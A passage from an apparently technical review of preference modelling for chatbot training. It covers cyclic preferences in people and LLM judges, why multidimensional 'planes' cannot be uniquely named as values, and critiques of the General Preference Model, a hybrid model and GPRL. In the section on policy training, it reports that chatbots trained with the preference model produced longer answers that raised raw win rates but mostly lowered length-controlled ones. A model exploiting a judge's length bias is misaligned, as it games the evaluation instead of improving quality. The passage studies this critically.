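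Human judges could produce the same effect. If annotators cared only about accuracy and nearly always chose the more accurate of two answers, however small the difference, an analysis of win probabilities would find a second and third plane in their choices. Both would correlate with accuracy in complicated ways, and a researcher might be tempted to name them as if they were separate values.

### What can make the dimensions unique

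Extra assumptions can remove the freedom, but the dimensions then depend on whether those assumptions are true.

The standard decomposition assumes planes at right angles and gives a unique set of planes if their weights differ. Strang and colleagues point out that the right angles make the coordinates uncorrelated for an item drawn at random from the pool. That would be a strange requirement for separate values. If honest answers also tend to be helpful, the coordinates for honesty and helpfulness should be correlated, and a method that requires uncorrelated coordinates will have to return different ones.

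Some models fix the coordinates by convention. *A Statistical Social Network Model for Consumption Data in Food Webs* (2010) describes feeding links by multiplying a number for one species by a number for another. Doubling all the first numbers and halving all the second leaves the products unchanged, so the model for the Benguela food web sets one of the numbers for bacteria to 1. The feeding links then determine the other species' numbers one after another, and a number of 2 means only twice the number for bacteria.

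Such conventions can make a result misleading. Spearing and colleagues show that in a model with free ratings and a free adjustment for each pair, n − 1 of the adjustments must be fixed in advance, and the fixed pairs must link all n items. They set every adjustment that involves the first item to zero. In softened rock-paper-scissors with rock as the first item, paper then has a rating of 2.197 and scissors −2.197, and a single adjustment of 6.59 for scissors against paper represents the whole cycle. To recover the symmetry, they then measure each matchup against an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

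Another possibility is to assume sparsity, meaning that most of the candidate effects are exactly zero. Strang and colleagues used a version of this assumption to name directions in poker. It works if the real trade-off involves few decisions, but if good play depends on many small adjustments at once, the sparsest direction may just be the easiest one to describe.

*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* models each item's strength as a single rating, a weighted sum of d recorded attributes plus a leftover score of its own. Without a restriction, the leftovers could absorb any change in the attribute weights. The paper shows that the solution is unique if at most k items have a nonzero leftover, 2k + d + 1 is no more than the number of items, and the attributes vary enough. This holds because the leftovers in any two solutions can differ for at most 2k items, so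 at least d + 1 items have the same leftovers in both, and those items are enough to fix the d attribute weights.

For 800 Pokémon and 25 attributes, k can be at most 387, so the recorded attributes would have to completely explain the strength of at least 413 Pokémon. That is a strong assumption even for a game with published statistics, and more so for chatbot answers, which have no official list of attributes.

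*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) gives every item its own score and instead assumes sparsity in the attributes, so that only a limited number of them, say five, matter. The solution is unique exactly when, for every set of up to twice that many attributes, the comparisons determine everything except the overall level of the scores. An attribute that never changes, such as a Pokémon's type, cannot meet this condition, because the items' own scores can reproduce its effect. Home advantage could meet it, since a team plays both at home and away.

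A model without free scores has to predict choices from the attributes alone. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), a choice depends only on the features that stand out in a given pair, with one weight per feature for the whole dataset. The weights are identifiable if and only if the differences between the compared items cover every direction in the space of features. Suppose the longer answer in every pair is also the more accurate one, and the difference in length, on some scale, is always twice the difference in accuracy. A weight of 1 on length and 0 on accuracy then predicts the same choices as a weight of 0 on length and 2 on accuracy. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these weights, so a developer would need to add some long answers with mistakes or some short, accurate ones.

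When a model uses measured attributes, someone has chosen and named them before the fit. If they recorded accuracy and length, the comparisons show only how much weight each receives. If the judges also cared about politeness and nobody recorded it, the model would attribute its effect to whichever recorded attributes tend to accompany it. The weights could then be wrong even if the data determined them uniquely.

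## Human choices: how often preferences form cycles, and why

The rules of a game can create cycles. Chatbot answers do not play against each other, so any cycle among them has to come from the judges. One person may combine several criteria in a way that no single score can reproduce. Several people may each rank the answers consistently but disagree with one another. Chance may also reverse some close choices. Psychologists have studied such cycles since the 1950s and still disagree about how many are real.

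### One person, several criteria

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, studied choices among possible partners who differed in several qualities. He argued that utility theory, which gives each option one number for how much a person wants it, does not describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. But Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's study among several that had found no significant cycles in people's majority choices.

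Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles. It used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

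Eight of 18 Harvard students showed signs of this pattern in a pretest. These eight came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair 20 times in all. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices. Participant 3 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 80%, c over d 95% and d over e every time, but chose e over a 75% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

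How often the pattern appears depends on the options. Tversky gave 36 other students a short test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, six when the steps in probability were larger, and eight when the steps in prize money were smaller. Tversky wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general.

He also proved a result about people who compare two options one attribute at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more attributes, cycles are impossible only if every advantage is proportional to the difference behind it. A judge with three values who mostly ignores small differences in accuracy but reacts strongly to large ones will therefore have a cycle somewhere, while a judge with the same values and proportional weights will have none. So we can learn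 from a cycle how someone combines values, but little about which values they have.

### Consistent orders that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most of the reported cycles do not come from intransitive preferences. In their example, an adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two proposed places is closer to where she is teaching. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices on any given day follow a consistent order, and the cycle appears only in the totals.

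The same arithmetic applies to three voters with these three orders, which is the paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. But such cycles can only be so strong. Any one order can satisfy at most two of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so for any mixture of orders

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

If the three favourites are equally strong, none can win more than 67% of the time. In softened rock-paper-scissors, each favourite wins 90% of the time. The three rates add up to 2.7, which is over the limit of 2, so no group of people who each rank the options consistently could produce these rates. Participant 3, a student, is also over the limit. The student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e 100% and e over a 75%, which adds up to 2.35.

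Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people exceed this limit by more than chance allows. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded it, but only participant 3 did so significantly. Among 107 sets of group data, including May's, 12 exceeded the limit and four did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. They also tested 18 students, whom they had not preselected, on three sets of gambles each. Two of the 54 resulting datasets exceeded the limit significantly, and both came from the same student.

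In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) replied by comparing this approach with another way of testing transitivity. The original test assumes that a person draws a preference order at random for each choice. If people keep one order for a whole session, their 20 choices between the same two gambles are not independent, and the significance levels may be wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires independence, and they put other gambles between the repetitions to make it more plausible.

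*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) posed a more direct challenge. A mixture of orders may fit a person's choices without being the best explanation, so the paper compared it with models that predict cycles. The comparison used usable data from 90 people in Tversky's study and four replications. For 27 of them, a model that breaks the limit on mixtures had strong statistical support. The share was 20 of 77, or 26%, after excluding the 13 people whom the original experimenters had picked because they seemed likely to have cycles. It ranged from 1 of 18 people in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues to 11 of 30 in another study.

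Ranyard and colleagues also used one set of choices to predict who would have majority cycles in another. A model with majority cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people they expected to have them, and for only five of the 31 others. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a difference, but a stable mixture of orders could, because mixtures can also create majority cycles.

The evidence therefore suggests that some people's preferences form real cycles when they choose between gambles designed to produce them. Even with those gambles, a consistent order or a mixture of consistent orders is enough to explain most people's choices. Ordinary choices probably contain fewer cycles, since nobody selects the options to produce them.

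### Cycles from chance

Counting cyclic choices is a poor way to identify people with cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues put each student's first choice for every pair of gambles in one table, the second choices in another, and so on, which gave 20 tables of ten triples for each dataset. Choosing by coin flip would make about 50 of those 200 triples cyclic. The 52 datasets that passed their test had between 0 and 55 cyclic triples, and the two that failed had 29 and 46. Many of the students with the highest counts were probably close to indifferent between the gambles.

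The share of triples found to be cyclic also depends on the amount of data. For *Street Fighter IV*, Gu and colleagues reported that 23.9% of triples were cyclic in a sample of 5,000 matches. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) counted 476 cyclic triples out of 6,545, or 7.3%, in 25,000 matches. The two counts may not use exactly the same definition, but we would expect the share to fall with more data if chance had produced many of the cycles in the smaller sample.

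### Majority vote over attributes

Makhijani and Ugander turned Condorcet's paradox into a model of items. In their majority-vote model, which was also part of the baseball comparison, the item that does better on most attributes wins. Chance affects each attribute separately. If there are three attributes, and p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities that an item comes out ahead on each, then

chance of winning = p1·p2 + p1·p3 + p2·p3 − 2·p1·p2·p3

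It helps to measure each probability from an even match, writing e1 = p1 − ½ and so on. The formula then becomes

chance of winning − ½ = (e1 + e2 + e3)/2 − 2·e1·e2·e3

The first part adds up the three edges, much like a single total score. If each edge is 0.05, this part contributes 0.075 and the product term only −0.00025. So when the items are close on every attribute, the results depend almost entirely on the total, which makes it hard to recover the separate attributes.

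As with blade-chest, fitting can also stop at an inferior solution. Makhijani and Ugander prove that this risk affects every model that computes win probabilities from numbers attached to items and allows cycles, because its log-likelihood cannot be concave (a shape with a single peak). If the logarithm of the win probability were concave in the items' numbers, averaging the three matches of a cycle (A against B, B against C and C against A) would give a match whose first item is favoured. But both items in that average match have the same numbers, so the match must be even. The result does not apply to Lee and Chen's convex method because it fits the whole table instead of numbers for each item.

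Makhijani and Ugander tested the majority-vote model on elections, Street Fighter and ratings of 100 jokes. Only 90 of the 161,700 triples of jokes were cyclic, yet the model's error on the jokes was 32% lower than that of a blade-chest model with the same number of parameters. Such rare cycles can hardly explain the gain, so it must have come mostly from describing the sizes of the preferences better.

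They measured how much the fitted attributes overlapped, but did not name them. For jokes, a single direction accounted for 72% of the variation in the three attributes, compared with 53% for Street Fighter. To interpret these figures, they simulated data with one real attribute and two coin flips. The main direction accounted for only 81% of the variation, so the fit attributed the other 19% to differences that did not exist. With three real attributes, the main direction accounted for 51%.

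### Three values in one plane

The earlier example of majority voting over three items also shows what happens when a plane represents several values. Suppose the three attributes are a judge's marks for honesty, helpfulness and brevity.

| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge who added up the marks would see a three-way tie, because each answer totals 6.

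If a win counts as 1, the matchup matrix is rock-paper-scissors on a different scale, so one plane reproduces it exactly. In the usual position, the points are A = (1.075, 0), B = (−0.537, 0.931) and C = (−0.537, −0.931). Neither coordinate is one of the three values that produced the plane. The first gives B and C the same number, although they differ in honesty, helpfulness and brevity, and the second puts the answers in the order B, A, C, which is not their order on any of the three.

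Turning the points 30° clockwise would make the first coordinate follow honesty exactly, and turning them another 120° would make it follow helpfulness. But the results fit equally well at every angle. With only three points in a triangle, any three numbers, even the answers' word counts, will match some direction, so the match with honesty is not evidence that the coordinate measures honesty.

Changing only one value doesn't isolate it in a single coordinate either. If B's honesty rises from 2 to 2.9, no result changes and B's point stays where it is. If it rises to 4, B beats A as well and the cycle disappears. With A and C held in place, B's point then has to move to (−1.612, −0.931), which changes both of its coordinates.

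We also can't tell from the plane whether the values conflict within one person or between people. Suppose a third of the annotators care only about honesty, a third only about helpfulness and a third only about brevity. Their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, as in the adviser's week. The favourite in each pair wins 67% of the time, and the points again form a triangle around the origin, though a smaller one. The strength of the cycle helps distinguish the two cases only if it exceeds the limit for mixtures. A single judge who compares each attribute with some noise can easily produce a cycle below that limit. If the chance of coming out ahead on an attribute follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the marks as ratings, the favourite in each pair wins only 58% of the time.

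### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators, which makes it cheap to collect every comparison needed to look for cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models from 2023 compare chatbots' answers to the same instructions. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position.

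With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three answers formed a cycle for 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in quality, and for 8.5% when all three were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of the chatbots, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge could not detect differences in the answers' quality, so its verdicts depended on biases. Rewording the judge's prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem, since earlier work with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement, according to *ELSPR* (2025).

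Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. Bradley–Terry scores based on comparing every chatbot with every other had a 96.4% correlation with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of comparing each chatbot with one fixed chatbot. A single score per chatbot can therefore work well even if some of the judgements behind it are cyclic.

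Language models also seem to be fairly consistent when they choose between gambles. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten of Meta's Llama models five sets of gambles, three of them based on Tversky's, and collected 60,000 choices. Their 600 tests covered both majority cycles and the limit on mixtures, and only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 involved versions trained to chat or follow instructions, but that is too few to show that such training causes cycles.

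Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistency, but they used a stricter standard. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and found that a single noisy order could not explain the choices in nearly all cases. Like Lee and Chen's test in StarCraft, theirs also counts triples in which an advantage is smaller than a single order would predict, so it does not measure how often cycles occur.

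They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the model either flips a coin, with some probability, or picks one of several lists of ratings at random and uses it to compare the two items. A list is easier to interpret as a value than a plane is, because a higher rating on a list helps an item against every opponent. On moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number of lists was 2.6 for human answers and ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B among language models.

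But the method also found 4.9 lists when OLMo 3 7B judged which of two cities had more people. Cities have one correct order by population, and comparing them involves no conflict of values, so the lists probably reflect different ways of guessing. In simulations, the method recovered up to four lists well but became less reliable with five. Chawla and colleagues mention that comparing items on several attributes can also create cycles, but their model assumes a mixture.

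No one appears to have published how often people's judgements of chatbot answers form cycles. To measure this, researchers would need at least three answers to the same prompt and many judgements of every pair. If the preferred answer in each pair won 58% of the time, as with the noisy judge of honesty, helpfulness and brevity, they would need about 150 judgements per pair to distinguish that from an even match. Ordinary training data for reward models often contain only two answers per prompt, too few to form a cycle.

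## The General Preference Model: several dimensions for judging chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues presented the General Preference Model, which uses planes to compare chatbot answers, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The model computes a preference embedding for each answer from the text, so it can place answers that no judge has compared. The planes improved some predictions, but much of the gain may have little to do with cycles or separate values.

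### From text to planes

The General Preference Model adds two parts to an existing language model. The first takes the language model's internal state after it has processed a prompt and an answer, and outputs 2k numbers, two for each of k planes. It rescales them so that their squares add up to 1. The other part, called the gate, uses only the prompt and outputs a weight of zero or more for each plane. For answers i and j to the same prompt,

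score of i over j = w_1 × (cross product in plane 1) + … + w_k × (cross product in plane k)

where w_1 to w_k are the weights for that prompt. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide this score by a constant of 0.1, called the temperature, and treat the result as the log-odds. A score of 0.22 therefore means a 90% preference.

The General Preference Model needs to run the language model only once per answer. Some earlier preference models take two answers together as input. They can also represent cyclic preferences, but they need 4,950 runs instead of 100 to compare every pair among 100 answers. Their results can depend on which answer comes first, but swapping the answers in the General Preference Model only flips the sign of the score.

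With one plane, the rescaling puts all answers on a circle of radius 1, so an answer's angle determines both of its coordinates. The score for a pair of answers is the plane weight times the sine of the angle between them. If the answers lie close together on the circle, the model is almost a Bradley–Terry model. For example, if the weight is 1, A is 12.7° ahead of B, and B is 12.7° ahead of C, then A beats B 90% of the time, and so does B against C. A beats C 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% under Bradley–Terry.

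With several planes, the rescaling forces a trade-off between them. An answer that lies 0.9 from the origin in one plane can be at most 0.44 from it in any other. If one plane stood for honesty and another for helpfulness, an answer far from the origin in the honesty plane would have to be closer to it in the helpfulness plane, regardless of its content.

The gate also makes it ambiguous whether a plane represents the same thing for every prompt. Judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so the data do not link the planes for one prompt to the planes for another. Plane 1 could represent accuracy and plane 2 style for a medical question, and the reverse for a poem request. If the weights switched too, every prediction would stay the same. A network tends to treat similar prompts alike, which makes such switches less likely, but the comparisons don't rule them out.

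Zhang and colleagues write that the model can "discover different subspaces corresponding to various preference dimensions automatically". They add that the gate lets it adapt to different users, although two users who send the same prompt get the same weights. Their experiments, including those in the appendices, measure the model's accuracy and the quality of chatbots trained with it. None compares any of these planes with helpfulness, correctness, style or any other attribute. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) later named such planes after values in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*.

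### Artificial cycles among four attributes

The experiment that comes closest to involving named values uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings of chatbot answers for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues searched it for sets of three answers whose ratings could form a loop. For example, A might have a higher honesty rating than B, B a higher helpfulness rating than C, and C a higher honesty rating than A. They labelled the higher-rated answer in each comparison as the winner, so A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each built from three of the four attributes.

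The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it can reach at most 66.7% over complete cycles. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues liken the results to random guessing.

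The perfect scores show that the model can represent cycles, as the mathematics of planes guarantees. They don't show that it recovered the four attributes. The researchers chose which attribute decided each pair so that the preferences would form a cycle, but the labels record only which answer won. The model could get every comparison right by placing the three answers to each prompt a third of a circle apart, in the right order. This arrangement would work just as well if the cycles came from word counts or random numbers.

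Memorisation is also likely. The model has two billion parameters and went through each small dataset 50 times. The test used different pairs from the training but the same answers, so the model did not have to recognise honesty in an unfamiliar text. Training on loops with randomly chosen winners would have been a useful control. If accuracy had still been 100%, the attributes could not have been the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues also had the four ratings for every answer, but they do not report comparing them with the fitted coordinates.

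They argue that cycles can arise even when the criteria stay the same and illustrate this with three answers to a request for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

In their account, A is more accurate than B, some evaluators prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These preferences are hypothetical. C is the clear winner on the ratings, with the highest total. It also beats B on three of the four attributes and A on two, with one tie. A cycle appears only if the deciding attribute changes from pair to pair, for instance from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness.

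The example also raises doubts about the ratings, because B has the top mark for truthfulness even though Zhang and colleagues say that it gives the wrong founding year and location. A plane that matched this rating perfectly would still not measure whether an answer is true.

Their explanation involves different evaluators, but a fitted plane can't show whether a cycle comes from one judge or from several who disagree. Ordinary training data may not settle the question either. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

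### Most of the gain comes with the first plane

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on about 80,000 comparisons and evaluated it on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one. They used two base models, Google's Gemma with two billion parameters (2B) and Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion (8B). The table shows average accuracy across ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

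| Numbers per answer | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley–Terry) | 74.85% | 90.56% |
| 2 | 80.33% | 91.37% |
| 4 | 80.43% | 91.60% |
| 6 | 82.29% | 91.86% |
| 8 | 81.00% | 91.90% |

The first plane accounts for 5.5 of the 7.4 points that the 2B model gained, and 0.8 of the 1.3 points that the 8B model gained. Because of the rescaling, a model with one plane has no more free numbers per answer than Bradley–Terry, so extra dimensions don't explain this largest improvement. Cycles probably don't explain it either, since separate pairs with one right answer each don't form any.

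The temperature may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues divide their own model's scores by a temperature of 0.1, but they give the Bradley–Terry penalty without one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both models with the same temperature and otherwise similar settings. The 2B Bradley–Terry model then scored 79.76%, almost five points more than in the original experiment, while Zhang and colleagues' model scored 80.99% with one plane and 80.79% with two. The first plane's advantage fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, and the second plane did not help. Zhang and colleagues had already revised their reported margin once, from up to 9.1% in a workshop version of their paper.

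The gains from later planes are also similar in size to the effects of minor design choices. When Zhang and colleagues removed the gate, the rescaling or both from the 2B model, its scores at the four embedding sizes ranged from 80.18% to 82.05%. With the gate but without the rescaling, the model scored 81.80% with one plane and 82.05% with four. They report only one score per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

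The improvement also varied by subject. The first plane raised the 2B model's accuracy by ten points in both kinds of chat but lowered it slightly on safety, where Bradley–Terry's 85.7% was higher than the accuracy at any larger embedding size. If the planes had separated harmlessness from other qualities, accuracy on safety would probably have risen.

### Longer answers in policy training

Zhang and colleagues then used the preference models to train a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in three rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote several answers to every prompt, the preference model compared them with each other, and training made the answers that did best on average more likely. They used two methods. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) averages each answer's probabilities of winning, and their own method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), averages its scores.

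This averaging turns the planes back into one number per answer, much like a rating measured against a pool of the chatbot's own answers. If three answers form a perfect cycle, each one's wins and losses cancel out, so training doesn't favour any of them. The planes can still change which answers have the best average, but the chatbot never receives separate feedback on each plane.

On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo compared the chatbot's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for GPT-4-Turbo's preference for longer answers. The table shows results from the third round, with Bradley–Terry (BT) first and the General Preference Model (GPM) second in each cell.

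| Preference model and method | Raw win rate, BT / GPM | Length-controlled, BT / GPM | Average tokens, BT / GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% / 45.61% | 40.01% / 36.06% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% / 48.25% | 42.21% / 37.74% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% / 41.64% | 42.55% / 39.45% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% / 41.54% | 40.37% / 38.98% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

Over all three rounds, these settings give 12 comparisons. The General Preference Model led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate in all 12, but to a lower length-controlled win rate in ten. The chatbot with the longest answers, at 3,249 tokens, clearly lost quality. It scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with two questions, compared with 8.03 before training and 8.26 when trained with Bradley–Terry.

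Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes capture how comprehensive an answer is, and comprehensive answers tend to be longer because they address more parts of a request. The added capacity may instead have captured length itself, and one of their results fits this explanation better. When they used a version of GPO that adjusts each update for the length of the answer, the length-controlled win rates after one round with the 2B models were practically equal, at 45.55% with planes and 45.51% with Bradley–Terry. The raw win rate was still five points higher with planes, and the answers were still longer. If the planes had captured real thoroughness, some of that lead should have remained after the correction for length.

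However, the extra length need not come from the extra dimensions. In the retrained comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, where the preference models used the same temperature, the third-round length gap with the 2B models and SPPO was 119 tokens instead of 362. The length-controlled win rates were again almost equal, at 40.25% with two planes and 40.08% with Bradley–Terry. That study used a different version of the chatbot and a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that differences in training caused some of the extra length that might otherwise be attributed to a "length dimension".

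Answer length is easy to measure, but neither paper reports how it relates to any coordinate. A trained model and the code to run it are public under the name *GPM Gemma 2B*, so other researchers could check. They could pad an answer with sentences that add no information and see in which planes its coordinates change.

### A separate score for overall quality

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, keeps the planes but adds an ordinary reward score r:

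score of i over j = (r_i − r_j) + weighted sum of cross products

This is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It has the same form as blade-chest and mElo, apart from the gate and the rescaling. The argument for adding the score is that a single plane cannot represent both a cycle and an item that beats every member of the cycle.

To prove this, suppose item D beats every member of a cycle. We can rotate the plane so that D lies at (d, 0), with d > 0. D's advantage over an item at (y1, y2) is then d·y2, so every member of the cycle must have a positive second coordinate. Dividing each member's first coordinate by its second then gives a strength, as in the two-score rating of Bertrand and colleagues, and the stronger member of any pair is the favourite. This puts the members in a consistent order, so they cannot form a cycle.

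Two planes are enough. Plane 1 contains the softened rock-paper-scissors triangle, with D at the origin. In plane 2, all three moves are at (1, 0) and D is at (0, −2.197). The moves tie with each other in plane 2, so their cycle is unaffected, and D beats each of them 90% of the time.

The paper also claims that, for any number of planes, there is some cycle to which no dominant item can be added. The proof has a gap, because it fixes the positions of the cycle's members by copying the same circle into every plane. Placing the members on a larger circle in a single plane would give the same log-odds and leave the other planes free for the dominant item. The claim does hold for tables whose exact log-odds need every plane and whose members surround the origin. Two planes are always enough if the model only has to get the winners right.

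To test the idea, the researchers built another dataset from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had three answers in an artificial cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned to recognise the dominant answer while still guessing within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned to recognise the dominant answer sooner than the General Preference Model with two planes, and ended with higher accuracy. With one plane, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, consistent with the proof that it can get at most five of the six comparisons for each prompt right.

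The hybrid model's lead is small on realistic data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and on its successor, RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. All models used the same training data and temperature.

| Model | Numbers per answer | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 79.76% | 90.46% | 55.93% | 70.10% |
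| General Preference Model | 2 | 80.99% | 91.14% | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 80.79% | 91.08% | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 82.20% | 91.84% | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 81.78% | 91.99% | 57.12% | 70.67% |

A second plane lowered the hybrid's score in three of the four columns. On RewardBench 2, planes without a separate score did worse than Bradley–Terry in three of four cases. Small design changes also changed scores by about as much as the hybrid's lead. Removing the unit-length rule from the two-plane 8B hybrid raised its score to 71.25%, higher than any score in the table.

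The paper highlights the Ties section of RewardBench 2, in which several answers are equally correct. The 8B hybrid scored 74.51% there, against 73.53% for Bradley–Terry. The published scores move in steps of 0.98 points, which suggests that the section has about 102 test items and that the hybrid led by one.

### Does the split make preferences easier to interpret?

According to the paper, separating overall quality from cycles "enhances interpretability". The researchers expect the single score to reflect general qualities such as safety and truthfulness, and the planes to reflect style, such as brevity.

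For this to work, the planes must not capture overall quality. The paper requires the embeddings to average zero, so that no answer has an advantage over the pool as a whole. But in the 2B hybrid with one plane, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, and their average is 0.53 from its center, so the answers crowd to one side. Depending on its angle, an answer's average advantage in this plane can be anything from −0.53 to 0.53 times the plane's weight. The "cyclic" part therefore works partly as a second quality score, and the researchers acknowledge that it may contain some quality signal.

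An average of zero over the whole dataset would not answer the question either, because judges compare answers only within a prompt, and the split between ratings and cycles depends on which answers are in the pool. If a prompt has just two answers, ratings alone can always reproduce the result, so there is no cyclic part. What the planes learn from such data depends on how much of the result the network fits with each of its parts.

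The chatbot training offers indirect evidence about how useful the planes are. The researchers trained chatbots with the hybrid model and a schedule that changes the balance between its two parts. In round t,

score = (1 + 1/√t) × quality part + (1 − 1/√t) × cyclic part

In the first round, this schedule doubles the weight of the quality part and ignores the planes. The planes get a weight of 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. With the 8B preference model, this schedule gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.90%, compared with 40.62% when both parts had full weight throughout. Reversing the schedule, so that the planes came first, reduced the win rate to 38.66%. The researchers see the original schedule as a sensible curriculum that starts with general quality and adds nuance later. The results are equally consistent with the planes adding little value, since the best result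 came from giving them the least influence.

With both parts at full weight, the answers averaged 2,245 tokens. Putting less weight on the planes shortened them to 2,171, but the reversed schedule also shortened them, to 2,192, so these results don't resolve the question of length.

An AI judge produced all these win rates. To check it, a human annotator compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on 442. This agreement supports using the win rates to measure which chatbot people would prefer, but it doesn't show what the two parts of the hybrid score represent. The researchers could have investigated that by comparing the quality score and the plane coordinates with the honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness ratings they had already used to build their artificial cycles, but they report no such comparison.

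## General Preference Reinforcement Learning: dimensions given the names of values

When Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with the General Preference Model, they averaged its planes into one number per answer. In May 2026, Umer and colleagues published General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which scores each plane separately and combines the scores only at the end. Their chatbot did much better than one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. They named the three planes after qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, but they report no measurements to support these names, and with their settings the preference data cannot determine the planes.

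### A separate score for each plane

Umer and colleagues first trained a three-plane preference model on Skywork-Reward, a public set of comparisons, and then froze it. Training the chatbot involves five steps for each prompt:

1. The chatbot writes eight answers.
2. For every answer and plane, the program averages the answer's cross products with the other seven. This gives each answer three scores.
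3. Within each plane, the program subtracts the mean of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that every plane has a variance of 1.
4. It multiplies each normalised score by the plane's weight and adds up the three results.
5. It makes answers with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot keeps the changes gradual.

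The last step comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that normally uses a single reward. If the chatbot wrote only two answers per prompt, each normalised score would be +1 or −1, so the total would be a majority vote over the planes.

Normalising each plane separately prevents a plane with large scores from dominating the others, but it also discards information about how much each plane matters. If the preference model had learned that one plane affects judges' choices four times as much as another, both would still contribute equally to training. And if the eight answers hardly differ in some plane, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns small, possibly random differences into a training signal as large as any other plane's.

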